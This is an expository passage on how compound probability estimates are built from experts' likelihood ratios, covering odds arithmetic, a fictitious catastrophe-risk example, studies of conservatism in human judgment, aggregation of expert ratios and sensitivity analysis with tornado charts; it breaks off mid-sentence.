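# How robust are probability estimates built from experts' likelihood ratios?

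## How judged factors become one probability

A compound estimate is a probability that an analyst gets by combining several separately judged inputs, usually by multiplying them. Engineers use such estimates for the chance that a nuclear plant operator makes a mistake, doctors for the chance that a patient has a disease, and researchers on catastrophic risk for the chance of a nuclear war or a pandemic that starts in a laboratory. Some inputs come from data. Where data are missing, experts estimate how strongly a piece of evidence bears on a hypothesis, or how much some circumstance raises a risk. Any of the experts' numbers may be wrong, some by a large factor, and multiplication carries the errors into the result.

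The method is most tempting for events without precedent. Human extinction, unlike house fires, has no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed published probabilities for existential hazards, a term they use broadly for threats of human extinction, the collapse of civilisation and comparable disasters. Of their 66 sources, 45% relied at least partly on opinion, with no direct reference to a specific model, data set or analytical argument. This group included every source on artificial intelligence.

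Splitting the question into parts is meant to improve on a bare opinion. Each part may have a precedent even if the whole has none, and a critic who disagrees with one number can replace it and recompute. Beard and colleagues describe a similar method, which they take from the risk researchers Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel. The assessor states how each piece of evidence changes the probability, leaving out their initial belief, so that other people can check each piece separately. Beard and colleagues had found nobody in the field who had done this well. They also point out that, however the question is split, the starting probability keeps much of its influence when evidence is sparse, whereas in most of science evidence accumulates until the starting probability hardly matters.

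### Odds and likelihood ratios

The arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds of a hypothesis H are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false:

O = p / (1 − p), and going back, p = O / (1 + O).

A probability of 2/3 corresponds to odds of 2 to 1, or 2. A probability of 1% corresponds to odds of 1 to 99, or about 0.0101. Odds and probability are almost equal when the probability is small, but very different when it is large, because odds have no upper limit.

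A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence E is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

LR = P(E | H) / P(E | not-H).

The vertical bar means "given". In medicine the ratio can come from counting patients. CEBM's *Likelihood Ratios*, a teaching page on evidence-based medicine, gives the example of a blood test for iron deficiency in people with anaemia. One result occurred in 731 of 809 patients with the deficiency (90%) and 270 of 1,770 without it (15%), so its likelihood ratio is about 6. If the doctor thought the chances were even before the test, this result raises the odds from 1 to 6 and the probability from 50% to 86%. An unprecedented catastrophe has no past cases to count, so an expert has to estimate the ratio.

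Multiplying the odds is legitimate because of Bayes' theorem, by which P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E). The same holds for not-H, with the same P(E) underneath. Divide the one equation by the other and P(E) cancels:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)] × [P(H) / P(not-H)].

On the left are the posterior odds, the odds after taking the evidence into account. On the right are the likelihood ratio and the prior odds, the odds before. With several pieces of evidence the step repeats, and the posterior odds after one piece serve as the prior odds for the next:

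posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ.

The formula is exact if LR₂ is the likelihood ratio of the second piece of evidence for somebody who already knows the first, LR₃ is the ratio of the third for somebody who knows the first two, and so on. But experts usually judge each piece by itself, and then the product is right only if the pieces are conditionally independent, meaning that both when H is true and when H is false, learning one piece doesn't change the probabilities of the others.

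In *Bayesian Updating*, Orloff and Bloom (2014) work through an example with made-up but usable numbers. Marfan syndrome, a disease of connective tissue, affects 1 person in 15,000. Certain eye problems have a likelihood ratio of 10 for the syndrome, and hands long enough for the thumb and little finger to overlap around the opposite wrist have a ratio of 9. If the two signs are independent both among people with the syndrome and among people without it, having both multiplies a patient's odds of the syndrome by 90. The probability is still only about 0.6%, because it started so low.

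Conditional independence is easy to confuse with plain independence, which almost never holds for useful evidence. Orloff and Bloom illustrate the difference with a drawer of dice that have 4, 6, 8, 12 and 20 sides. Someone takes one at random and rolls it twice. Given the die, the first roll does not change the probabilities for the second. But for an onlooker who does not know which die it is, a 7 on the first roll makes an 11 on the second more probable, because it rules out the two smallest dice. Two good signs of the same hypothesis likewise tend to occur together, and this alone is no reason not to multiply their ratios. Multiplying becomes a problem when the signs would tend to occur together even if we knew whether the hypothesis was true, for example because both derive from the same data.

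Many analysts prefer log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because on that scale likelihood ratios add instead of multiplying. Evidence for the hypothesis is positive, evidence against it is negative, and doubling the odds is a step of the same size as halving them. The practice predates its use in risk analysis. In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good recalls that Alan Turing worked with these ratios and their logarithms on wartime codes in 1941. Good calls the logarithm of the ratio the "weight of evidence" and adds it to the initial log-odds to get the final log-odds.

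### A worked example

In a fictitious example, experts assign a prior probability of 1% to the hypothesis that a new technology will cause a global catastrophe this century. They then judge four pieces of evidence: a near miss with the technology (A), a worrying laboratory result (B), a computer simulation that also suggests danger (C), and a successful test of a safeguard (D). The first three support the hypothesis, and the fourth counts against it.

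The experts also express their uncertainty as an error factor. An error factor of k means the expert is 90% sure that the right value lies between the estimate divided by k and the estimate times k. For the prior, the error factor applies to the odds.

| Input | Estimate | Error factor | 90% range | Log-odds | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | 1:99 | 3 | 1:297 to 1:33 | −4.60 | 1.0% |
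| A, near miss | 5 | 5 | 1 to 25 | +1.61 | 4.8% |
| B, laboratory result | 3 | 2 | 1.5 to 6 | +1.10 | 13.2% |
| C, simulation | 2 | 2 | 1 to 4 | +0.69 | 23.3% |
| D, safeguard test | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 to 1 | −0.69 | 13.2% |

The four ratios multiply to 5 × 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 15. The posterior odds are 15/99, or 0.152, and the probability is 0.152/1.152, or 13.2%. The ratios for C and D cancel, but the uncertainty about each still carries into the result. The order of the evidence affects the intermediate figures but not the final probability.

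At the lower end of the range for A, the likelihood ratio is 1, which means that the near miss would have been just as probable if the technology were harmless. An expert who gives a ratio of 5 with an error factor of 5 is therefore quite sure that the near miss is not evidence of safety, but not at all sure whether it suggests danger.

### Multipliers and chains

Many compound estimates don't use likelihood ratios. A common alternative is to multiply a baseline probability or rate directly, as in SPAR-H, a method for estimating human error in American nuclear plants. The baseline chance of an error in a simple action such as pressing a button is 0.001, and the analyst multiplies it by up to eight factors for conditions such as time pressure, stress, training and the quality of the written procedures.

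For small probabilities it hardly matters whether the factor goes on the probability or on the odds. With the numbers of the worked example, 1% times 15 is 15%, against 13.2% by way of odds. For larger probabilities the two part company, as a factor of 3 shows:

| Starting probability | Probability × 3 | Odds × 3, as a probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 3% | 2.9% |
| 10% | 30% | 25% |
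| 40% | 120% | 66.7% |

A probability of 120% is impossible. Users of SPAR-H can run into the same problem when several factors are unfavourable at once, and for that case Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2012), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, give a corrected formula. With p for the baseline and k for the product of the factors, it is

new probability = kp / (1 + (k − 1)p).

The formula kp / (1 + (k − 1)p), where p is the starting probability and k is the judged factor, is offered as a way to keep the result below 1. It is equivalent to multiplying the odds by k. Multiplying the probability by k instead gives a result too high by a factor equal to the formula's denominator. That factor is 1.02 when k is 3 and p is 1%, and 1.8 when k is 3 and p is 40%.

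Another repair is possible if the baseline is really a rate, such as a number of events per century. Tripling a rate is coherent, and the impossible figure comes from treating the rate as a probability. Suppose events arrive at a steady rate that leaves a 40% chance of at least one in the century, and so a 60% chance of none. Tripling the rate for one century is equivalent to keeping the original rate for three, so the chance of no event is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, and the chance of at least one is about 78%. "Three times the risk" on a baseline of 40% can therefore mean 67% or 78%, and an analyst who collects multipliers from experts should settle beforehand which of the two they mean.

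A likelihood ratio also differs in meaning from the factor by which a probability rises, and the difference matters even when the two numbers are close. The likelihood ratio describes the evidence, so people who disagree about the prior can in principle agree on it, whereas the rise in probability also depends on the starting point. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 15 multiplies a probability of 1% by 13, a probability of 10% by 6, and a probability of 50% by less than 2. Good rejects the ratio of final to initial probability as a measure of evidence for reasons of this kind. A multiplier that an expert judged against a low baseline will therefore overstate the effect if somebody applies it to a high one.

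The remaining common form is a chain of conditional probabilities. The analyst describes a route to the catastrophe as a series of steps and judges the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

Beard and colleagues cite an estimate by Martin Hellman, who calculated the probability of a nuclear war by multiplying factors for a sequence of four events leading to it through a crisis like the one over Cuba. The product cannot exceed 100%, because every factor is at most 1. The formula also doesn't require conditional independence, as long as the expert judges each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. But the product is the probability of only one route to catastrophe, so the probabilities of any other routes must be added.

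A chain makes the reasoning visible but does little to make people agree. The starkest case in the review concerns research that makes influenza viruses more transmissible. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby on one side and Ron Fouchier on the other both treated a resulting pandemic as the product of two events, an infection acquired in the laboratory and a failure of biosecurity. Their answers differ by a factor of more than ten million. Because they used the same model, the whole gap comes from their inputs.

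Beard and colleagues rate such simple models low for rigour, handling of uncertainty and usefulness, and high only for accessibility, meaning that a small research group can manage them. They acknowledge that the ratings are informal, and none of the ten methods they list scores well on every criterion. In a reply the same year, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) pointed out that, in these ratings, the easier a method is to use, the worse its results tend to be. In *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accepted this but argued that researchers in the field could easily improve both ease of use and the quality of results.

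### What "robust" means

An estimate is robust if what we care about stays roughly the same under plausible changes in the inputs, which can mean changes within the experts' own 90% ranges. We may care about the probability itself, the risk's rank among other risks, or the decision based on the estimate, and each requires a different test.

Which test matters depends on how the estimate will be used. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, Methodologies and the Evidence Base in Existential Risk Assessments*, note that insurance may require the actual probability of a catastrophe, whereas a policymaker setting priorities may only need to know which of two catastrophes is more probable. For groups that only want to coordinate their work, a bound everyone accepts can be enough, even an extreme one.

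Suppose the near miss in the worked example turns out to be worthless as evidence, so that its likelihood ratio is 1 instead of 5, which is within the experts' range. The probability then drops from 13.2% to 2.9%, so the figure is not robust. Whether the ranking changes depends on the rival hazard. A rival at 1% still ranks second, but one at 5% now ranks first, unless its own estimate relied on the same near miss and has dropped too. The decision depends on the precaution. One that is worth taking at any probability above 1% is still worth taking, but one that is worth taking only above 10% is not. A decision can also be uncertain when the figure is stable. If the probability could range only from 12% to 14%, most people would call it very stable, but somebody whose precaution is worth taking only above 13% would still not know whether to take it.

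In GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, his summary of the reply to Beard and colleagues, Baum argues that quantifying a risk is arguably important only when it affects what somebody does. An action that would reduce a risk and has no downside is good whatever the size of the risk. Most actions have some downside, so the probability usually matters to some decision, but it may matter much less than the width of its range suggests. Rowe and Beard quote an estimate that puts the annual probability of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia, with 90% confidence, between 0.001% and 7%. As a figure, that is close to useless, since the ends of the range differ by a factor of 7,000. But Rowe and Beard conclude that an upper bound as high as 7% a year is itself a reason to pay the risk more attention, though they expect some readers to conclude that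 a risk so poorly known can be left out of policy.

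## How experts judge likelihood ratios, and how far off they are

The accuracy of a compound estimate depends on the judgments that go into it. Psychologists tested how well people judge the strength of evidence, mostly in the 1960s and mostly with students. Their experiments give some idea of how uncertain an analyst should be about a ratio such as the 5 for the near miss.

### Ways of asking for a ratio

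The obvious way to get a likelihood ratio from experts is to ask for two conditional probabilities and divide one by the other. In the worked example, the experts would judge how probable the near miss was if the technology is going to cause a catastrophe, and how probable it was if not. The psychologist Ward Edwards and his colleagues at the University of Michigan tried this method with 777 short reports they had written about an imaginary international crisis. Six of them set out to judge the probability of every report under every hypothesis, but they could not do it, as Edwards recounts in *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems* (1966). The probability of a report depended mainly on how detailed it was, whether or not the detail was relevant to the hypotheses. For example, a cake decorated with candied edelweiss at a diplomatic reception is less probable, under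 any hypothesis, than one decorated with candied flowers of any kind, but the choice of edelweiss has no bearing on war. That detail lowers both probabilities by the same factor, so it cancels in the ratio. The team therefore asked for ratios directly.

Experts also have difficulty estimating the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is false. Coupé, van der Gaag and Habbema (2000), in *Sensitivity analysis*, point out that the medical literature often gives the probability of a symptom in people with a disease but not in people without it, so experts have to estimate the second probability themselves. They add that experts are often reluctant to give exact numbers, and that asking them to mark a probability on a line from 0 to 100% can produce highly inaccurate ones. Errors in small probabilities matter most. An expert may see little difference between 1% and 2%, but the likelihood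 ratio is twice as large with 1% in the denominator as with 2%. An advantage of asking for both probabilities is that experts can't forget the denominator. Otherwise, an expert may consider only how well a near miss fits a dangerous technology and overlook that harmless technologies have near misses too.

When Edwards's team asked for the ratio itself, they asked participants which hypothesis made the report more probable, and how many times more. Participants were mainly tempted to judge how probable war was, instead of how probable the report was given war or peace. A ratio judged this way already includes the prior, so the formula counts the prior twice. Edwards found that people could learn to avoid this mistake, but it took a fair amount of talk and practice.

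Experts can also choose a word, such as "moderate support", which the analyst later converts into a number. The Digital Consciousness Model, an attempt to estimate whether AI systems are conscious, uses a nine-point evidence scale. University of Dundee's *Robustness*, a guidance page for forensic scientists, allows them to report an interval of ratios when they cannot justify a single value. It uses the same intervals to keep their wording consistent. If a word covers ratios from 10 to 100 and three pieces of evidence all receive it, the product of their ratios could be anything from 1,000 to 1,000,000. An analyst who picks a number within the interval is making a judgment that appears to be the experts'.

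### Conservatism

Most of the early evidence on accuracy comes from experiments with bags of poker chips. In *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, Phillips and Edwards (1966) told participants that some bags held 60% blue chips and 40% red, and the others the reverse. The experimenter picked a bag at random, drew chips from it and asked after each draw for the probability that the bag was mostly blue. A blue chip has a likelihood ratio of 60/40, or 1.5, and a red chip cancels a blue one. According to Edwards, people who had seen 25 more chips of one colour than of the other gave a probability of 80 to 90% that the bag was mostly that colour, when the correct probability is above 99.99%.

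People change their minds in the right direction but by less than Bayes' theorem requires, which psychologists call conservatism. Phillips and Edwards found that the effect did not depend on the prior or the amount of data, but weakened as each chip became less informative. Edwards gives figures for 12 participants who answered in odds. He measures conservatism by the power to which the correct likelihood ratio must be raised to get the participants' answer, so 1 is perfect and anything below 1 is conservative. The last column of the table follows from the two before it.

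| Colours in the bag | Correct ratio per chip | Power | Ratio per chip implied by the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55:45 | 1.22 | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| 70:30 | 2.33 | 0.52 | 1.55 |
| 85:15 | 5.67 | 0.32 | 1.74 |

The participants barely distinguished strong evidence from weak. A chip from the 85:15 bag should move the odds more than four times as far as one from the 55:45 bag, but in their answers it moved the odds only 1.3 times as far. They also overrated the weakest evidence. Edwards (1965), in *Human Processing of Equivocal Information*, reports that people in a different task also overreacted, but only when each piece of evidence was nearly worthless. Asking for odds instead of probabilities made people less conservative, but they were still quite conservative.

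Suppose the experts in the worked example made errors of this size, so that each of their four ratios is the square root of the right one (a power of 0.5). The correct product is then 225 instead of 15, and the probability is 69% instead of 13.2%. But an analyst has no good reason to apply that correction, because students guessing about bags are a poor guide to experts on a technology, and for weak evidence the correction would go the other way. Some of the students' caution may also have been sensible, since anyone who suspected the experimenter wasn't drawing at random should have given the chips less weight.

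### Leaving the multiplication to a machine

Edwards proposed a Probabilistic Information Processing system, or PIP, in which people judge one piece of evidence at a time and don't do the arithmetic. In the version that Edwards, Phillips and colleagues (1968) describe in *Probabilistic information processing systems*, people estimate a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence and each pair of hypotheses, and a computer combines the ratios by Bayes' theorem.

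The largest trial had 34 students, who spent about ten hours learning the history and politics of an invented world of 1975. Acting as Pentagon duty operators, they then worked through 18 scenarios, each with 60 reports from radar, spies and satellites. They compared each of five possible wars with continued peace. Eight students judged likelihood ratios, which a computer multiplied. The others combined the evidence in their heads and, after each report, gave the odds of war, the probability of war or a fair price for insurance against it, depending on their group. Edwards meant the insurance group's task to resemble how commanders worked at the time.

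The groups agreed well about which way the evidence pointed, but not about how strongly. The PIP group's final odds had correlations above 0.85 with those of every other group. Yet in scenarios where the PIP group's multiplied ratios gave odds of 99 to 1 for war, the students who stated odds directly were at about 4 to 1, and those who priced insurance were at about 2 to 1.

Edwards concluded that PIP was at least twice as efficient as its nearest competitor, but this treats the more extreme answer as the better one. Nobody could calculate the right answer for an invented world, and he acknowledges that the trial couldn't show which of the groups was biased. If the eight students had exaggerated every ratio, PIP would have looked even more efficient. The other experiments he reviews had mixed results. Multiplying nurses' ratios for patients recovering from surgery also gave much higher odds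 than the nurses' own overall judgments, but again there was no right answer to compare them with. In a simulated bombing task where the experimenters did have a standard, the machine's results were better than unaided judgment in one study and slightly worse in a more complicated follow-up.

In a smaller trial, six of the students could see the current probabilities while they judged and five could not. The final log-odds of those who could see them moved only about 65% as far as the others'. Edwards suspects that they were partly adjusting their ratios until the total looked right. The size of the effect is uncertain with so few people, but hiding the running result has no drawback, so experts filling in the worked example should not see the column headed "Probability so far".

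### Misjudged evidence or bad arithmetic?

People may give conservative answers because they misjudge each piece of evidence, or because they judge the pieces well enough but combine them badly. Psychologists disagreed about which was the cause. The distinction matters here because a computer can combine the ratios for people but cannot correct ratios they have misjudged. A person's final answer may not reveal the cause. *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* notes that a weak response after a single piece of evidence could equally mean that the person underrated the likelihood or held a stronger prior than the experimenter assumed.

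Two studies suggest that people are bad at combining evidence. In *Conservatism in complex probabilistic inference*, Phillips, Hays and Edwards (1966) showed participants simulated radar dots and displays of how probable a dot was in each of twelve sectors under each of four hypotheses, so participants only had to combine the evidence. According to Edwards, when the correct probability was 95%, they answered between 50 and 75%. Edwards also mentions an unpublished study in which people supplied their own conditional probabilities and were still conservative.

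Lawrence Phillips measured the two kinds of error separately in a doctoral experiment, which Edwards includes in his report. His participants were six editors of the Michigan student newspaper. A computer had counted how often each of 30 pairs of letters began or ended a word in each editor's articles. The editors judged whether each pair was more common at the beginning or the end, and how many times more common. These were likelihood ratios about something the editors knew well, and, unusually, the experimenter knew the right answers. The pair "th", for example, was about 12 times as common at the beginning.

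The editors were not very good at judging the ratios. On a log scale, the correlation between judged and true ratios averaged 0.50 at the first attempt and 0.60 at the second, and five of the six editors understated the differences. At the second attempt, a true ratio of 10 became about 1.8 on the fitted line for the most cautious editor and about 33 on the line for the one who exaggerated. Most of the editors also leaned towards beginnings, as if they had multiplied every ratio by a constant, which was between 1 and 1.7 at the second attempt.

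Phillips then showed the same editors sequences of ten letter pairs and asked them to state, after each pair, the odds that the sequence came from the beginnings of words rather than the endings. The likelihood ratios implied by these odds were much closer to 1 than the ratios the editors had given directly. Phillips concluded that people both misjudge evidence and combine it badly. A third explanation, that people may avoid extreme answers whatever they believe, appears in the title of Du Charme (1969), *A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference*.

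When Phillips multiplied the judged ratios by machine, one product pointed to the wrong hypothesis and another was more extreme than the evidence justified. This is the most worrying result for a compound estimate, because errors in the same direction multiply. If every ratio is 1.7 times too high, ten of them make the odds about 200 times too high. The results became orderly only after Phillips removed each editor's constant bias, so Edwards's summary that such systems perform roughly as well as theory allows is generous. Phillips could make that correction because he knew the true ratios, which are not available to someone estimating the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe.

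### PROSPECTOR

An early use of judged ratios on a large scale was PROSPECTOR, which Richard Duda, Peter Hart and their colleagues at the research institute SRI developed in the 1970s. It was an expert system, a program that reasons from rules supplied by specialists, and it assessed sites for mineral deposits. For each rule, a geologist gave two numbers. One was the ordinary likelihood ratio, for use if a geological sign was present. The other was the ratio for its absence:

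P(not-E | H) / P(not-E | not-H).

The likelihood ratios for a sign's presence and absence constrain each other, because both depend on P(E | H) and P(E | not-H). If the presence of a sign favours a deposit, its absence must count against one. Experts nevertheless tend to say that a sign is strong evidence when present and means nothing when absent. Strictly, that is impossible, because absence has a ratio of exactly 1 only if the two probabilities are equal, and then presence has a ratio of 1 too. The claim is nearly right for signs that are rare with or without a deposit. A sign with a probability of 2% where there is a deposit and 0.1% where there isn't has a ratio of 20 when present and 0.98 when absent.

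The same check works on the worked example. If a near miss has a probability of 50% with a dangerous technology and 10% with a harmless one, its likelihood ratio is 5. A record without near misses would then have a ratio of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. An expert who would not be reassured at all by such a record should reconsider the ratio of 5.

### Combining several experts

Suppose three experts judge the near miss and give ratios of 1, 5 and 25. Their arithmetic mean is 10.3, and their geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is 5. In the worked example, the final probability is 23.8% with the arithmetic mean and 13.2% with the geometric mean.

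The geometric mean is the better choice because it doesn't depend on which hypothesis the analyst names first. If one expert gives a ratio of 10 and another gives 1/10, they disagree symmetrically, and the geometric mean is 1. The arithmetic mean is 5.05 in favour of the hypothesis, but if both ratios are restated for its negation, the arithmetic mean is 5.05 in favour of the negation. Taking the geometric mean is the same as averaging the logarithms, which is how Edwards averaged across his participants. However, a single extreme expert can dominate the geometric mean. Two ratios of 10 and one of 0.001 have a geometric mean of 0.46, which counts the evidence against the hypothesis even though two of the three experts think it strongly favours it. Whichever mean the analyst uses, multiplying the experts' ratios together would be a mistake, because they all judged the same near miss and a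 product of 125 would count it three times.

Averaging can't remove an error that all the experts share, so it also matters how they arrive at their numbers. A common procedure is the IDEA protocol ("investigate", "discuss", "estimate", "aggregate"), which Victoria Hemming and colleagues set out in a practical guide in 2018. Each expert first privately gives the lowest and highest plausible values and a best guess. A facilitator then shows the group everybody's answers without names, and the experts discuss their reasons and clear up ambiguities in the question, but they don't have to agree. Afterwards each expert gives a second private estimate, and the facilitator combines these mathematically, often with a simple mean. For likelihood ratios, the facilitator should average the logarithms instead. The discussion can reveal, for example, that two experts mean different things by "near miss",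 but it can also spread one expert's mistake to the rest.

Some risk analysts now use language models as additional experts. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, follow the IDEA protocol to estimate harm from the misuse of AI. Because few people know both AI and the relevant kind of harm, they also use estimates from language models, after comparing the models' answers with those of human experts. They ask for probabilities and quantities, not likelihood ratios, and call the approach nascent. If language models agreed with human experts, they could replace them at lower cost, but the agreement would not show that either is right. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on actual harm to check such estimates against. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), based on a workshop with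 22 experts, still lists well-calibrated estimates from human experts as difficult to obtain. Running one language model many times is also no substitute for a panel, because averaging the runs reduces random variation but leaves whatever errors the model learned in training.

### Whether a ratio can itself be uncertain

In the worked example, the experts put a 90% range around each ratio. Forensic statisticians have argued for years about whether such a range makes sense.

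Franco Taroni, Silvia Bozza, Alex Biedermann and Colin Aitken argued in 2016 that a likelihood ratio should not be given a range. In their view, a probability expresses how sure a person is and is not an estimate of some true value in the world, so a range would express uncertainty about one's own uncertainty. A forensic scientist who doesn't know how common a type of glass is should average over the possibilities to get one probability. That probability, and the ratio calculated from it, already include the scientist's uncertainty about the glass.

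Lund and Iyer (2024), in *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations*, agree that probabilities are personal, and conclude that a juror cannot simply take over an expert's ratio. The juror needs a ratio for the expert's statement, which is the probability that this expert would say this if the hypothesis were true, divided by the probability that the expert would say it if the hypothesis were false. Suppose an expert reports a ratio of 1,000, and that in tests with known answers the same expert gave such reports in 80 of 100 cases where the hypothesis was true and in 2 of 100 where it was false. A juror who relies on those tests should use a ratio of 0.80/0.02, or 40. Lund and Iyer call multiplying one's own prior odds by the expert's ratio "Deferential Bayes", and consider it a departure from Bayesian reasoning. In an earlier article (2017), they urged experts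 to show how much a ratio changes under other reasonable assumptions. An analyst who multiplies experts' ratios into a compound estimate faces the same problem as the juror, usually without any test results.

Other forensic scientists look for practical ways to show how firm a ratio is. In *Using sensitivity analyses in Bayesian Networks*, Taylor, Hicks and Champod (2016) change the data behind each probability, observe how far the ratio moves, and use the result to decide which experiments to do next. University of Dundee guidance suggests choosing a value nearer to 1 when a range of values is reasonable. This protects both sides in court from overstated evidence, but it is a poor rule for risk analysis. If the experts in the worked example took the end of each range nearest to 1, the four ratios would multiply to 1.5 instead of 15, and the probability would be 1.5%.

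An expert who is unsure of a probability should average its possible values before calculating the likelihood ratio, rather than average the possible ratios. Suppose an expert is sure that P(E | H) is 0.5 but thinks P(E | not-H) is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.19. The ratio is then either 50 or about 2.6, and the average of the two is about 26. Averaging the two probabilities first gives 0.1, and dividing 0.5 by 0.1 gives a ratio of 5. Counting cases shows why 5 is correct. In 1,000 cases where the hypothesis is true, the evidence turns up 500 times. In 1,000 cases where it is false, the evidence turns up 100 times: 5 times in the 500 cases where the probability is 0.01, and 95 times in the 500 where it is 0.19. The evidence is therefore five times as common when the hypothesis is true.

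The average of 26 is too high because it gives both possibilities equal weight even after the evidence has appeared. If the hypothesis is false, the evidence is a strong sign that 0.19 was the correct probability, since that possibility accounts for 95 of the 100 false cases with the evidence. Weighting the ratios of 50 and 2.6 by 5% and 95% gives the correct ratio of 5. The geometric mean, 11, is also too high. With a prior of 1%, a ratio of 26 gives a probability of 21%, while a ratio of 5 gives 4.8%.

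So Taroni and colleagues are right that the update needs a single number, and that this number already includes the expert's uncertainty. But the ratio of 5 depends on the expert considering 0.01 and 0.19 equally likely to be correct. Someone who thought 0.01 was nine times as likely as 0.19 would get a ratio of 18, and someone who thought the reverse would get 2.9. Learning which probability was correct would change the ratio to 50 (for 0.01) or 2.6 (for 0.19). A range can usefully show how far reasonable people differ, or how far the ratio could move with better information. It does not give the chance that the hypothesis is true, and averaging the ratios inside it does not generally give the right update.

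An expert who gives a range for a likelihood ratio should also say which of the two probabilities behind it is in doubt, because the right single ratio depends on that. Take the near miss, with an estimate of 5 and a 90% range from 1 to 25, and assume that the expert's doubt about the logarithm of the ratio follows a bell curve. If all the doubt is about how probable a near miss is with a dangerous technology, the right ratio is the mean ratio under that curve, about 8, and the final probability is 20%. If it is all about how probable a near miss is with a harmless technology, the right ratio is about 3 and the final probability is 9%. The worked example's ratio of 5 and final probability of 13.2% are right if the two probabilities are equally and independently uncertain.

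## Changing one input at a time

An expert's likelihood ratio can easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. To see how much the error matters, an analyst can change that ratio, keep the other inputs fixed and recalculate the estimate. When the estimate is a plain product of ratios, a short derivation shows the effect without recalculating.

The posterior log-odds, L, are a sum:

L = ln(prior odds) + ln LR₁ + ln LR₂ + … + ln LRₙ.

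If the logarithm of any one ratio goes up by 0.1, L goes up by 0.1. To turn this into a change in the probability p, recall that p = O / (1 + O), where the odds O equal e to the power L. Differentiating gives

dp/dL = O / (1 + O)² = p(1 − p).

In the worked example p is 13.2%, so p(1 − p) is 0.114. Raising a ratio by 10% adds 0.095 to its logarithm, and the probability rises by about 0.095 × 0.114, or 1.1 percentage points, to 14.3%. The rise is the same whether the ratio is the 5 for the near miss, which becomes 5.5, or the 0.5 for the safeguard test, which becomes 0.55. Raising the prior odds by 10% also has the same effect.

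The same proportional change in any ratio therefore has the same effect on the result, so how much each ratio adds to the result's uncertainty depends only on how uncertain that ratio is. The near miss is the strongest evidence in the example, but if the experts knew its ratio exactly, it would add nothing to the uncertainty of the result.

### The tornado chart

To compare the inputs, the analyst moves each one from the low end of its range to the high end while holding the others at their estimates, and draws the resulting range of probabilities as a bar. With the widest bar at the top, the picture looks like a funnel, so analysts call it a tornado chart. For the worked example, with the experts' 90% ranges, it looks like this (the vertical stroke marks the estimate of 13.2%):

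```
                  0%        10%       20%       30%       40%
A, near miss         ==========|==============================   2.9% to 43.1%
Prior odds             ========|==================               4.8% to 31.3%
B, lab result            ======|==========                       7.0% to 23.3%
C, simulation            ======|==========                       7.0% to 23.3%
D, safeguard test        ======|==========                       7.0% to 23.3%
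```

The bars for B, C and D are identical because all three have an error factor of 2, even though their ratios are 3, 2 and 0.5 and D lowers the probability while B and C raise it. When a model only multiplies its inputs, the bars are in the same order as the error factors, so the chart isn't needed to rank them. The chart is more useful for models that also add terms or use the same input in several places.

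Each bar extends further to the right than to the left because p(1 − p) grows as the probability approaches 50%. On the log-odds scale the bars would be symmetrical, and the bar for A would extend 1.61 in each direction. Their lengths in percentage points also depend on the values of the inputs held fixed. If the ratio for the near miss is 1, the bar for B runs from 1.5% to 5.7%, but if the ratio is 25, it runs from 27% to 60%.

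A tornado chart's reliability depends on its ranges. If one expert gives a 90% range and another gives the most extreme values they can imagine, the second expert's input will look more important than it is. Laskey (2013), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Probability Assessments in Bayesian Networks*, compares this method with calculating the rate of change at the estimate, as the p(1 − p) rule does. Rates of change don't require ranges from the experts, but they are accurate only for small changes. For the near miss, extending the rate at 13.2% to the bottom of the range would give a probability of −5%. Laskey suggests using rates of change to find the inputs that might matter, then asking experts for ranges on only those inputs.

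### When the input is a probability

The rule of equal leverage applies to ratios but not to the two probabilities behind each ratio, which are often what the experts judge. If a is P(E | H) and b is P(E | not-H), then ln LR = ln a − ln b, so the final probability p changes at the rate p(1 − p)/a when a changes and −p(1 − p)/b when b changes. A given error in a or b therefore matters most when that probability is small.

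*Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (Henrion, 2013) gives an example from a model for diagnosing root disorders in apple trees. The model is a Bayesian network (or belief network), a diagram in which arrows connect variables that influence each other, with a table of conditional probabilities for each variable. A compound estimate built from conditionally independent likelihood ratios is a very simple network, with an arrow from the hypothesis to each piece of evidence.

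In the apple tree example, a plant pathologist put the probability that trees in the region had suffered cold stress at 95%, or odds of 19, after a warm autumn and cold spells without snow cover. The pathologist put the probability of hearing no reports of cold stress at 0.025 if it had occurred and 0.95 if it had not. If no reports come in, the posterior odds are 19 × 0.025/0.95, or 0.5, and the probability of cold stress drops to 33%. If the pathologist had said 0.1 instead of 0.025, the odds would be 19 × 0.1/0.95, or 2, and the probability would be 67%. Changing one judgment by 0.075 therefore raises the final probability by about 0.33 and makes cold stress more likely than not.

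Henrion notes that this happens because the weather and the lack of reports conflict, which leaves the probability in the middle of the scale. If reports of cold stress had come in, the same change in the pathologist's judgment would have moved the probability only from 99.73% to 99.71%. He also points out that 0.1 is four times 0.025, and that the posterior odds also quadruple. The error looks amplified only if we measure it by subtraction.

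A sensitivity function shows the effect of an input over its whole range. With everything else fixed, P(H and E) and P(E) are each linear in any single probability x in the network, so the answer, which is one divided by the other, always has the form

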